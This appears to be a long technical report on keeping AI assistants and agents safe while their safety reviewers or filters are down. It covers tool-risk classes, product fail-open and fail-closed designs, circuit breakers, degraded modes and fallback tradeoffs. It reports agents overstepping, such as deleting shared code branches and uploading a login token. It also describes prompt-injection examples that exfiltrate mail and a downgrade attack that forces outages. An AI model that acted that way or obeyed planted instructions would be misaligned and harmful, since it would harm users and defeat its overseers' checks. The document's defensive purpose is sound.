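An agent that loses its action reviewer can usually keep reading data and making changes that somebody can undo. Actions that destroy data, spend money or send information outside should wait until the reviewer returns. Under those limits, a coding agent can often get partway through its task, and a mail assistant can do nearly everything except send messages.

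When a chatbot's answer goes unchecked, a person usually still decides whether to act on it. Someone wrongly advised to delete a database table can choose not to, but an agent with access to the database runs the command itself. Microsoft (2026) compares an agent's tool calls to running code, because tool calls can send emails, update records and start other processes. The agent plans its next step from the result, so one unchecked mistake can lead to several more.

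An agent can cause harm even when no one is attacking it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's log in which an agent was too eager. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. A third, told by a user to "cancel my job", tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

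### Four kinds of tool

An operator can sort an agent's tools in advance by what happens if a call turns out to be wrong.

| Kind of tool | Examples | What an unchecked call can do | During an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Open a file, search a mailbox, look up an order | Bring in hidden instructions or private data | Usually continue |
| Reversible change | Edit a file with a saved history, write a draft, add a label | Waste time and need repair | Continue, and keep a record |
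| Irreversible change | Delete files without a backup, alter a live database, make a payment | Cause a lasting loss | Block |
| Outside communication | Send mail, post publicly, open any web address | Leak data that nobody can recall | Block |

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes similar distinctions between searching support tickets, changing records, sending information outside and administering a service. It suggests judging an agent by the most serious thing it can finish before somebody else has to decide. By that measure, an agent that reads customer files and drafts replies is much safer than one that also sends the replies, though it could still disclose the files by some other route.

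An agent can't tell from a tool's name alone whether an action is reversible. Editing a file is reversible in a folder with version control, which keeps earlier versions, but may be irreversible without it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, recommends starting in read-only mode in folders that lack version control. Similarly, pushing a team's private code to a public repository leaks it, though pushing it to the team's private repository is routine.

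An agent can leak private data just by opening a web page, so web access is easy to mistake for a read-only tool. The agent can put private text in the page's address, and whoever runs the site can then read that text in their logs. By default, Codex searches a stored index of web results instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to hidden instructions. An agent that never contacts the live site also can't pass data to the site's owner.

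Labels supplied by the tools themselves are another weak point. Codex always asks for approval when an outside tool is labelled as destructive, but this works only if the tool's developer has labelled it. OpenAI's enterprise guide warns that a read-only connection may gain write access after an update. An operator should keep its own list of tools and treat the actions of any tool missing from it as irreversible. Like a blocklist, the list should be a plain table on the operator's own machines.

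### How three products handle a missing verdict

In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software first applies the user's own rules, which allow some actions, forbid others and send others to the user. It then allows reads and ordinary edits in the working folder, apart from a few protected locations. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewing model, including most shell commands and network requests.

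Anthropic's servers now do this review in many sessions. If the server gives no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action, tells the agent whether one retry could help, and sometimes makes it wait before trying again. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, Claude Code ends the agent's turn, according to Anthropic's guide to error messages. The user can restart the count by sending another message. Earlier versions denied each action immediately and never ended the turn, so an agent could keep trying actions throughout an outage.

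While the reviewer is down, the agent can still read the code and write a fix. Whether it can test the fix depends on the user's rules. A narrow rule that allows one test command takes effect before the review, so it should keep working. Without such a rule, the agent can't find out whether the fix works.

In some sessions, Claude Code itself sends a separate request to a model that reviews the action. If the conversation is too long for that request and the software can't shorten it, an interactive session shows the user an ordinary permission prompt. In a session without a user, the action doesn't run because nobody can approve it. If the reviewing model is unavailable, Claude Code denies the action in both kinds of session, but the user can carry on with read-only work.

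Claude Code lets through one kind of unreviewed material, which is a subagent's report. When an agent hands part of its task to a subagent, the reviewing model normally examines the subagent's work before the main agent reads the report. If the reviewing model is unavailable, the main agent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. This is less risky than it sounds because the subagent's individual actions went through the usual steps, and the main agent's next actions will too.

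Codex relies more on a sandbox, a boundary enforced by the operating system. By default, the agent can read files, edit the project folder and run commands there, but can't use the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that reviews only requests to cross this boundary. If the review times out, the review session fails or the reply is unreadable, the action does not run.

Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. After a denial, it instructs the agent not to seek the same result through a workaround, but to find a materially safer route or ask the user. If both cases produced the same message, agents would either abandon harmless steps after a timeout or keep retrying dangerous ones after a denial.

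*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to an automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. If the reviewer were down, the sandboxed actions, about 93% of the total, would continue, but Codex would block the other 720. It would therefore block about 100 acceptable actions for each one the reviewer would have denied.

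The effect on whole tasks would be much larger. If boundary crossings were spread evenly across actions, 47% of ten-action tasks would contain none, but only about 2% of 50-action tasks would. Crossings probably cluster in certain tasks, such as those that install software, so more tasks would finish than this suggests. The share of long tasks that finish would likely still be far below the 93% of actions that continue.

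Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building company agents, took the opposite approach. It lets a customer connect an outside monitor, and sends the monitor the user's message, the recent chat and the proposed tool call. When Microsoft announced the feature, the agent treated the call as approved and went ahead if the monitor didn't reply within one second.

An example in Microsoft's instructions for developers shows what can then go wrong. A user asks an agent to email a customer, John Doe. The agent looks up the right address, but the call it prepares also blind-copies hacker@evil.com. In the example, the monitor spots the extra address and blocks the email. If the monitor took 1.1 seconds to respond, the email would go to both addresses.

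Administrators can now change this. Microsoft's setup guide, still marked as prerelease, describes a "Set error behavior" option for when the monitor is late or returns an error. The agent is still allowed to respond by default, but administrators can choose to block the query instead. A later note in the guide describes only the old behaviour, so an administrator who wants blocking should test it with a deliberately slow monitor.

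| | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot Studio with an outside monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer checks | Most actions other than reads and ordinary edits in the working folder | Requests to leave the sandbox | Every tool call |
| When no verdict arrives | The action doesn't run | The action doesn't run | The action runs, unless an administrator chose blocking |
| What continues | Reads, ordinary edits, actions the user has already allowed | Anything the sandbox permits | Everything by default |

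Copilot Studio calls the monitor before every tool, so its blocking option is less selective than the other two designs. Even an agent that only looks up shop opening hours would presumably stop working. This makes Microsoft's default easier to understand, as does the product's built-in protection against prompt injection, which is separate from the outside monitor. But blocking would be better for an administrator whose agents can send mail or change records.

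Developers who build their own agents have to make this choice themselves. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* notes that applications built with the company's tools don't inherit Codex's reviewer. For agents that do cybersecurity work, it advises blocking an action if its review times out or is unavailable.

### Taking tools away from a mail agent

Suppose an assistant reads a user's mail, searches the web and sends mail, and the check for prompt injections goes down. A spam message then arrives with hidden instructions to collect private messages and forward them to a stranger. The assistant may well ignore the instructions, but the operator can no longer count on a separate check to catch them.

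Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses nearly the same example. It recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes material from untrusted sources, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate outside. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as a person's approval. The theft in the example requires all three, so removing any one prevents it.

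However, a single tool can have more than one of these properties. A mailbox contains both untrusted and private messages. Web access brings in untrusted pages and can also send data out.

| What the operator removes | How hidden instructions can still arrive | How private mail can still get out | What else can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Mail and web pages | Sent mail or a web address | Fraudulent mail in the user's name |
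| Web access | Mail | Sent mail | Fraudulent mail in the user's name |
| Reading mail | Web pages | The agent can't read any to leak | Fraudulent mail in the user's name |
| Sending mail | Mail and web pages | A web address | False summaries, altered drafts |
| Sending mail and opening live pages | Mail and stored search results | Only if the user sends it | False summaries, altered drafts |

Removing web access alone achieves little here, because the spam message still arrives and the agent can still forward the mail. Removing access to the inbox protects its contents, but a hostile web page could still make the agent write to people in the user's name. Removing the ability to send messages blocks the most direct way to leak private mail. If the operator also stops the agent from opening web addresses it composed, the agent has no obvious way to leak the mail without the user's help. Meta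 suggests the same limit for a travel assistant, which may open only web addresses that a trusted source has returned.

An operator could also let the agent read only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends. That would keep spam out, but the operator would have to remove web access too, and a friend's account can be hacked. This restriction therefore works better alongside other limits than alone.

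If the agent has read an unchecked message before the operator acts, blocking further mail comes too late, because any hidden instructions are already in the conversation. Removing the agent's ability to send messages and open live pages still works. When the check is available again, the operator should use the check to scan what the agent read during the outage, or start a fresh session, before restoring those tools.

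An agent that drafts email replies without sending them is good enough for many users. Most of the work in answering email is finding the facts and wording the reply, and the user can send a finished draft in a few seconds.

Drafting protects the user only if they look at the draft. Most people would notice a message to a stranger containing half their inbox, but far fewer would notice a changed account number in a reply about an invoice. The assistant can help by displaying every recipient, including blind copies, and every attachment. A fixed rule can also block messages to anyone the user hasn't named or written to before. Drafting is of little use for an agent that works overnight, because its drafts wait until someone is awake to review them.

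Meta wrote the rule because no check reliably detects prompt injection, so the rule applies even when every service is running. An operator who already follows it will lose little when the check goes down. The rule covers only the worst results of prompt injection. Meta says it does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and an agent with no untrusted input can still delete the wrong job.

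How urgent it is to remove tools depends partly on the main model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. With no extra safeguards, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, 19.03% succeeded, and OpenAI's reviewer reduced that to 5.83%.

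On those numbers, losing the safeguards would matter a lot for one model and very little for the others. I would not plan around a figure as low as 0.09%, though. Anthropic paid for this comparison with its main rival, and the testers had tuned the attacks to an older Claude model that wasn't in the comparison. They also left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools. An attacker who tuned the hidden text to the model in use would probably succeed more often.

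### Tasks interrupted halfway

An outage often begins in the middle of a task, and starting again is risky because the agent may repeat something it has already done. Claude Code has the same problem when its connection to the main model drops partway through a response. If the response already contains a complete tool call, Claude Code doesn't resend the request, since that could run the call twice. It keeps the finished part of the response, runs the complete calls and continues from their results.

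OpenAI's tools for developers can pause an agent before a sensitive action. The software records the proposed call without running it and saves the state of the task. The application can store that state and resume the same run once someone has approved or rejected the call. OpenAI designed this for human approval, but it works just as well when a safety service cannot return a verdict. Any held request needs fresh checks, but after those, a 40-step task that stopped at step 31 could continue from there.

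An agent that saves its state can still stop at an unsafe point. Suppose an agent is moving a traveller to a later flight. It cancels the old booking, the reviewer goes down, and the gateway then blocks the new booking, leaving the traveller with no flight. The outage would do less harm if the agent had booked the new seat first, since the traveller would have two bookings and could cancel one.

In general, an agent should put the irreversible step last. If the order can't change, the gateway could get verdicts on both steps before running either. This works only if the gateway fixes the exact details of both steps in advance. Claude Code, for example, can deny a call that other software altered after the review, because the verdict no longer covers what would run.

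Some blocked actions would have made things safer. For example, an agent may need approval to close a firewall port that it opened for a test, or to remove a public link that it created to a file. If the gateway blocks every change, the port or link stays open for the whole outage. The operator can prepare by pre-approving a few narrow clean-up actions, such as closing a port that the agent opened in the same session. A broad permission to "undo changes" would be a mistake, because it could also allow the agent to delete things.

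If the operator decides to end the task instead, stopping the agent may not be enough. According to OpenAI's enterprise guide, a login token already passed to another service can remain valid after the task ends. Cancelling the token doesn't stop work already under way, so the operator has to stop the agent and cancel the token, then find out what the agent changed and repair it. A log that separates blocked attempts from completed actions makes this much quicker, since only completed actions need repair.

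### Asking a person instead

When the reviewer is down, the user is the obvious substitute. The best figures on how well this works come from a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default on several of its plans. Through a research company, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

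The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat.

The human testers were not much use as a second check either. They stopped only six of the 116 commands the model missed, or about 5%. If their misses had been unrelated to the model's, they would have stopped about 16.

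Anthropic designed the comparison, makes the reviewing model and was announcing a product that depends on it. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they would have lost nothing if a folder were deleted, so they were probably less careful than they would be with their own work. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for any particular team, though a more realistic setting would have to change people's behaviour a lot to close the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

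Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those prompts are for safe commands, so a careful reviewer might approve nearly as many. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own modes, and people who approve actions by hand may do different work.

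Reviewers would be more likely to tire during an outage. In OpenAI's figures, 7.2% of actions need approval, and at that rate a user would see 50 prompts after about 700 actions. If one person reviewed every prompt in a long session, they would eventually reach the range where Anthropic's testers stopped one dangerous command in 20. Blocking the actions that need approval would be safer, and in a short outage it would cause little more than a delay.

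People reject requests more often when they are asked fewer, more meaningful questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections are probably about the approach rather than danger, and Anthropic didn't plant dangerous plans to test whether users would catch them. Even so, it makes sense to ask someone to approve one plan instead of 50 commands, provided that the gateway then restricts the agent to that plan.

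Careful experts are better reviewers than the average tester. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the reviewing model missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic wrote that switching to the model is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt closely, and still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. During an outage, an operator could send the few irreversible actions that can't wait to a named engineer who knows the system. OpenAI's enterprise guide advises showing reviewers an action's effect, the resource involved and the destination. For example, "Delete 4,112 customer records from the live database" is easier to judge than the command itself.

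Blocking actions is also risky, because frustrated users may switch the checks off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions already start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Trębacz and colleagues describe OpenAI staff who had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which allows almost anything. A user who has waited 20 minutes for a reviewer could do the same in seconds, and might well forget to undo it.

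## How should a service enter, announce and leave a degraded mode?

A service should enter a degraded mode as soon as a check stops giving reliable results, and leave it only after the check has passed a series of tests. Switching modes needs care, because failure-handling code seldom runs and often contains mistakes.

### Noticing that a check has failed

A gateway can count timeouts and errors. It has nothing to count when a safety service replies on time but labels everything safe.

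DNSFilter, which filters web traffic by category, had a similar incident on 20 June 2025 (Pingoru, *DNSFilter incident*, 2025). According to DNSFilter's *Domain Categorization & System Load*, some sites, including msn.com, temporarily lost their category labels. Websites still loaded, but the company warned customers that its filtering might have been wrong.

Klymok (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, reported a filter that was configured to block content but never did. Klymok discovered this by trying to trigger every category. This is one user's report, and a setup mistake may have been the cause, but the test method was sound.

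An operator can do the same thing automatically by regularly sending the safety service prompts it should block. *Build vs Buy for Guardrails* recommends running a fixed set of labelled cases against the live service and tracking the results by category, because vendors can change their classifiers without notice. The set needs at least one prompt per category, since one category can fail alone, as in Cloudflare's October fault. It also needs some harmless prompts to detect a service that blocks everything. The test prompts must skip the verdict cache, which could otherwise keep returning correct verdicts from before the fault.

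Testing 14 categories once a minute takes about 20,000 checks a day, twice the number of messages handled by an assistant that receives 10,000 a day. Testing every ten minutes takes about 2,000 checks, which is more manageable.

The share of messages that the service blocks is another clue, and *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* recommends an alert when it rises or falls. In the earlier example, a working check blocks 670 of 10,000 messages a day, or about seven every 15 minutes. If traffic is steady, the chance of seeing no blocks in a given 15-minute period is only about one in 1,000. For a category that normally produces one block a day, it would take a week without blocks to give the same confidence, whereas a test prompt would reveal the fault in minutes.

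Developers can see an error without recognising what it means. In *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer had seen the error for four days and described the problem as missing tool calls. Another participant pointed out that the message seemed to mean no filtering had taken place.

### A switch with three states

A circuit breaker is software that temporarily stops calls to a failing service. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes its three states, shown here with sample thresholds for a safety check.

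| State | Where checks go | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed (normal) | To the safety service | It opens if half of the last 100 calls fail |
| Open | To the fallback | It becomes half-open after 60 seconds |
| Half-open | Ten trial calls to the service, the rest to the fallback | It closes if all ten succeed and reopens if any fails |

The terms "open" and "closed" for a circuit breaker come from electrical circuits and don't indicate whether a service fails open or closed. A gateway whose breaker is open can still block every message.

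When the breaker is open, the gateway goes straight to the local guard, or to whatever else the operator has prepared. If the gateway has a two-second limit, this saves every user a two-second wait for a verdict that isn't coming.

The numbers in the table are the defaults in *CircuitBreaker*, the documentation for the Java library Resilience4j, but the rule for closing comes from Microsoft. *CircuitBreaker (faulttolerance) Configuration*, which documents the Helidon library, gives defaults of 60% errors and a five-second wait. Both libraries' error thresholds are high for a safety check. At the table's settings, the breaker would almost never open if a service failed on a steady 20% of calls, and a gateway that fails open would keep letting 20% of messages through unchecked. A threshold of 10% or 20% is easier to justify. Until the breaker opens, the gateway should send each check that times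 out to the fallback individually.

The breaker also reacts more slowly when traffic is low. Fifty failed calls take about a second at 50 checks a second, but about seven minutes at 10,000 checks a day. An assistant with little traffic therefore needs a smaller sample.

Two of Resilience4j's other defaults could cause trouble. The library counts any exception, an error signal in the code, as a failed call. If the operator's code raises an exception when the service blocks a prompt, the breaker will count correct verdicts as failures unless the operator excludes that exception. The library can also open the breaker when calls are slow, but by default a call is slow only after 60 seconds, so a gateway that times out after two seconds will never record a slow call.

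Closing the breaker should be harder than opening it. Resilience4j uses the same 50% threshold for both, so a half-working service can make the breaker switch back and forth. If the service still fails on 30% of calls, there is an 85% chance that fewer than five of the ten trial calls fail. The breaker then closes, and users depend on a faulty check again. Under Microsoft's rule, all ten calls have to succeed, which happens about 3% of the time. Because the breaker tries again every minute or so, it would still close after about half an hour on average. Requiring three perfect rounds in a row would almost rule out closing while the service is this unreliable.

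A trial call should count as a success only if the service returns the right verdict. Otherwise, a service that restarts and labels everything safe will pass all ten trials. Using the test prompts as trial calls makes it possible to check the verdicts, and it avoids relying on a service that may still be broken to screen users' messages.

Microsoft warns against using one circuit breaker for several independent providers, because when one fails, the breaker can block calls to the healthy ones. An operator with separate image and text checks should give each its own breaker.

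People also need to be able to operate the breaker manually, since a breaker that counts errors will miss a silent fault. Microsoft and AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* both recommend manual control. In Resilience4j, a breaker forced open stays open until someone changes it, and it is easy to forget because the library records no metrics in the meantime.

The controls for entering and leaving a degraded mode must work when other systems don't. *Defcon* (Meza, Gowda and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta switches off less important features when its services are close to overload. Staff do this with a command-line tool that relies on as few other systems as possible. Google learned a similar lesson in 2017, when an incident logged many users out of their devices and services. Its teams had expected to manage the incident through the company's own chat and video tools, according to Google's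 *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*.

### Telling people what has changed

Users need to know which features are missing, whether to wait, and whether the assistant may block ordinary questions by mistake. They will probably notice the degraded mode even if the service doesn't announce it. When Meta tested reduced features on several products at once, users sent more problem reports than usual, even though the core functions still worked.

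Developers need to know which checks ran on each response, because a status page can't show whether a particular answer passed its checks. The gateway could attach a field that lists those checks and the model that produced each result. An application for children could then withhold any answer checked only against a keyword list.

The operator's staff need an alert for every kind of bypass and a running count of bypasses. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* warns against leaving this information in a log that someone finds only after the incident. Staff should also be able to see when the mode started and what it takes away from users. At Meta, engineers write a short summary of what each level of reduced service affects. The people managing an incident use it to choose a level, and the communications team uses it to answer questions.

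Announcing publicly that a check is down also lets attackers know when to try. In October, Cloudflare named the failing detection in its notice while engineers were still working on a fix. But keeping quiet leaves customers who rely on the check unable to take precautions. A school that knows its filter is down can supervise pupils more closely or turn off the assistant for an hour.

A reasonable compromise is to tell users immediately what they can't do, such as "Image uploads are paused", and tell business customers privately which checks are down. The operator can publish the full account afterwards. Withholding the details delays attackers only briefly, because they can notice the missing features or be customers themselves, so the fallback has to work even against people who know about it.

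### If an attacker can choose the moment

Suppose a rented service catches 90% of harmful messages and the local guard that replaces it catches 70%. If random faults stop the service for 0.5% of the year, the average catch rate is 89.9%. The downgrade problem is that an attacker who can cause the outage only has to get past the 70% check, so the system is only as strong as its fallback. If the gateway fails open, the attacker only has to get past the main model's own refusals.

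*Build vs Buy for Guardrails* argues that safety services tend to fail during unusual traffic, which often comes with abuse, but it gives no data for this. Even if the claim is wrong, the downgrade problem remains, because one capable attacker is enough to cause it.

Failing closed prevents the downgrade, but it lets anyone who can stop the checks shut down the whole assistant. An operator can instead limit what an attacker gains from an outage.

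If checks fail for only one account, the gateway should restrict only that account. It shouldn't give the account a weaker check, because a failure that affects nobody else is suspicious. If one function loses its check, only that function should change. When a fault affects every account and function, the operator has less room to target restrictions, but can still block an agent's irreversible actions from the start.

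A time limit also helps. For example, the local guard might work alone for up to 30 minutes, after which the assistant moves to a stricter mode unless a named person extends the limit. The limit should apply to the day's total outage time, because otherwise several short outages would give an attacker as much time as one long one.

Permissions should tighten as the operator becomes less sure what is happening. A general assistant with some tools might follow a plan like this:

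| Time without reliable verdicts | Likely state of knowledge | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | Probably a brief fault | Chat with the local guard, read files, write drafts |
| 5 to 30 minutes | Cause unknown | Chat with the guard's stricter setting, no uploads or tools |
| Over 30 minutes | Attack not ruled out | Give vetted answers only, unless a named person decides otherwise |

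If the vendor confirms an ordinary network fault, the operator can reasonably stay at a milder step for longer. Without such evidence, the plan is to tighten the limits, but staff will feel pressure to loosen them as complaints build up. Deciding the steps in advance makes it harder for staff to loosen the limits.

Steps like these have worked in practice at Meta, though for managing load rather than safety. During a surge in demand for Facebook on 27 October 2022, staff switched on mild feature reductions at about 6:35 am and stronger ones 40 minutes later. They restored the features at about 8:00.

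### The case against fallbacks

All these arrangements add software that runs only when something else has broken. Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at Amazon, argues against such software in *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (2019). Gabrielson defines fallback as using a different mechanism to get the same result, such as a small local guard in place of a rented service, whereas failover repeats the same work on another copy of the service. Amazon almost never uses fallbacks.

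Gabrielson's main objection is that engineers can't easily test a fallback under the conditions that trigger it. A mistake can stay hidden for months or years, and by then the people who wrote the code may have forgotten how it works. The fallback is usually worse than the main method in some way, or the company would use it all the time. It also starts when the rest of the system is least able to cope.

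Amazon had a major outage of this kind around 2001. Its website had started to show shipping speeds for every product, and each web server kept those speeds in a cache. If the cache failed, the server queried the main database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, and the queries from every web server locked up the database. The entire website went down, and Amazon's fulfilment centres worldwide stopped because they relied on the same database. Without the fallback, the cache failure would only have removed shipping speeds from the website.

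If an assistant's fallback is to have the main model check every message, the model suddenly has to do all the checking on top of its normal work. It could become overloaded, and a fault in one check could then make the whole assistant unavailable. Google describes a similar mistake during a YouTube outage, when a risky attempt to reduce the load set off a cascading failure, in which one overloaded part brings down others.

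Systematic evidence also indicates that code for handling failures is often wrong. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 failures chosen at random from serious bug reports for five systems that store or process data across many machines. In 48 of them, all or most users lost access or data. In 44 of those (92%), the system could have survived the original error, but the code meant to handle it was faulty.

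Many of the faults were basic. In 35% of the 48 cases, the code ignored the error, shut everything down over a minor problem, or contained a note such as "TODO" where the handling should have been. Missing handling marked by one such note led a 4,000-machine cluster to fail. In another 23%, any test that ran the faulty lines would have exposed the mistake.

The most common basic fault, in 25% of the cases, was ignoring the error or only logging it. A gateway that handles a missing verdict this way fails open, even if nobody chose that policy.

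Yuan and colleagues looked only at failures, not at errors that software handled correctly, so these figures don't show how often fallbacks fail. The five systems are also databases and similar software, and one of them, HBase, accounts for 21 of the 48 cases. The study suggests that testing is easier than engineers may expect. Three machines were enough to reproduce 98% of the 198 failures, and small automated tests could reproduce 77%.

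### Using the fallback every day

Gabrielson recommends running a fallback all the time if a system can't do without it. A service can get results from both the primary and fallback methods and choose between them at random, so that faults in either appear during normal operation. Gabrielson considers this arrangement failover rather than fallback.

A local guard could check every message alongside the rented service and make the final decision for a random 1%. In the example with 200 harmful messages a day, the guard would decide about two of them. If the guard catches 70% of harmful messages and the rented service catches 90%, the assistant would miss one extra harmful message every two or three days. The operator would also pay for the guard's hardware all year, but would know that the guard works and can handle the full load.

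Amazon also avoids fallbacks by sending out data before anyone needs it. Its cloud sends customers' virtual machines login credentials that stay valid for many hours, so a fault in the delivery system does no immediate harm. An operator can send blocklists and guard models to its gateways in the same way. Credentials that expire also limit how long a machine can keep using old permissions.

Gabrielson prefers making the main system more reliable to adding a fallback, but an operator can't do that when another company runs the safety service. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and an assistant that fails closed is down with it. Google's rule of thumb is that a service aiming for 99.99% availability needs dependencies that reach 99.999%. For dependencies that fall short, Google lists failing open and graceful degradation among the remedies. Renting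 a second safety service would be closer to failover, although both services could still fail from the same cause.

Meta's experience is the best evidence that a company can keep degraded modes in working order. Meza and colleagues report that Meta used its system on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger for more than three years and avoided many dozens of likely overloads. A typical measure shows comments in chronological order instead of ranking them with a model.

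Meta tests these measures on between 0.01% and 2% of users, for 15 minutes to 36 hours, and on all users every quarter. It also redirects traffic away from whole data-centre regions to simulate a disaster, and staff act out invented emergencies. Testing has to continue because the effect of each measure changes as the products change.

The researchers built the system they describe. It reduces the servers' work, whereas a local guard adds to it, so their results are better evidence for switching off features than for replacing checks. Smaller operators also can't copy the percentages, because a service with 10,000 messages a day receives only about 100 in 15 minutes, and 1% of that is about one message.

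A small operator can replay a day of recorded traffic with the rented service disconnected, which tests the switch to degraded mode without giving real users a weaker check. It can then hold a live rehearsal on staff accounts, which should include slow replies, wrong verdicts and a total outage. The rehearsal should also test how quickly staff can turn the degraded mode off, because Google warns that complicated degraded modes can start when nobody wants them.

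### Returning to normal

A recovering service can fail again if all its traffic returns at once. Google gives the example of a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second and starts to crash at 11,000. If only a tenth of its servers are healthy after the crash, traffic may have to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the service recovers. Automatic repairs can add to the load. DNSFilter's software tried to restore the missing labels, but sent so many requests that it overloaded internal systems and delayed the repair.

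An operator could send 5% of checks to the recovered service, then 20%, 50% and 100%, with a full round of test prompts before each step. The local guard would handle the rest, and new messages would take priority over any backlog. Tools that send mail, spend money or delete data should come back last.

During the outage, the gateway should label every message, answer and action with the checks that item missed. Microsoft suggests recording requests in a journal while a circuit breaker is open, so the system can replay them later. The operator has to keep this record itself, because the vendor may not have one. Microsoft, for example, doesn't store prompts or answers for its content filter.

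Once the service has spare capacity, it can scan what went unchecked. If the assistant with 10,000 daily messages failed open for two hours, about 830 messages would go unchecked, 17 of them harmful. With the catch and false-alarm rates from the earlier example, the scan would flag about 15 of the harmful messages and 41 harmless ones. Since most of the flags would be wrong, a person should review them before suspending anyone's account. The scan should start with actions that agents completed, because some may still be reversible. It can also cover messages that the local guard blocked, so that the operator can tell users when a question was harmless.

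A scan can let the operator delete hidden instructions from an assistant's memory, take down a public link, remove an unsafe answer from the cache or warn someone who received a fraudulent email. The operator can't recall the email or make a user forget instructions they have already read. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* dismisses removing text that someone has already seen as theatre. A scan may also alert a person to a message about suicide several hours late, when a reply is still worth sending but may not arrive in time.

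## How do the modes compare, and which suits which assistant?

Most assistants need a combination of modes and a fixed point at which they stop. The table compares the modes separately, along with the two extremes of serving every request and refusing every request.

| Mode | Harm it still stops | Service it keeps | Main cost | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve everything unchecked | Only what the main model refuses | All of it | Harmful answers and actions get through | Any harmful request the main model will answer |
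| Keyword list and cached verdicts | Listed words, fixed strings, texts already judged | Nearly all | False alarms on innocent uses of listed words | Rewording, or another language |
| Small local guard model | Many harmful requests, including some in new wording | Nearly all | Year-round hardware and extra false alarms | Unfamiliar attacks, or more traffic than it can check |
| Fewer features | Harm that needs a missing feature | The remaining features | Users lose whole functions | Harm through a permitted feature, such as plain chat |
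| Held requests | Whatever the normal check would stop | All of it, late | Waiting, and private text in storage | A backlog that outlasts users' patience |
| Agent without risky tools | Deletions, payments, most leaks | Reading, drafting, reversible edits | Unfinished tasks | A dangerous tool that the operator listed as safe |
| Refuse everything | All harm from the assistant's answers and actions | None | Every harmless user loses the service | Someone who wants the assistant offline |

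Keyword lists and guard models both check messages, so a harmful message that both miss gets through. Switching off a feature or a tool limits what the assistant can do in response to any message, including one that every check has missed. For an assistant that can act, a guard model plus a tool restriction therefore usually gives stronger protection than two guard models.

### Harmless refusals per harm prevented

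In this example with invented numbers, 100,000 requests arrive during an outage, and 500 of them are harmful. The main model answers every harmless request and refuses 80% of the harmful ones, so 100 requests would get a harmful answer.

| Mode | Harms stopped (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 99,500) | Extra harmless requests blocked per extra harm stopped, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
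| No check | 0 | 0 | – |
| Keyword list | 20 | 995 | 50 |
| Small guard model | 70 | 2,985 | 40 |
| Refuse everything | 100 | 99,500 | 3,217 |

Switching from the guard model to total refusal prevents 30 more harms but blocks 96,515 more harmless requests, or about 3,217 for each additional harm prevented. An operator should switch only if it considers one of those harms worse than blocking about 3,217 harmless requests.

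With these numbers, the keyword list is never the best choice if the guard model is available. An operator willing to block 50 harmless requests to stop one harm should also be willing to block 40, and so should go on to the guard model. The list is still worth keeping in reserve because it works even when the guard model's machine runs out of memory.

Running the list alongside the guard model adds little. If the list catches a fifth of the 30 harms that the guard model misses, it stops six more harms but blocks about 965 more harmless requests, or about 161 for each extra harm stopped. If the only harmful requests it catches are ones the guard model also catches, it adds only false alarms.

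The general formula for moving from one mode to a stricter one is:

extra refusals per harm prevented = G × (f₂ − f₁) / (H × (1 − r) × (c₂ − c₁))

G is the number of harmless requests, H is the number of harmful ones, and r is the share of harmful requests that the main model refuses. The false-alarm rates of the current and stricter modes are f₁ and f₂. Their catch rates are c₁ and c₂, counting only the harmful requests that the main model would answer. For the move from the guard model to total refusal, the formula gives:

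99,500 × (1 − 0.03) / (500 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.7)) = 96,515 / 30 ≈ 3,217

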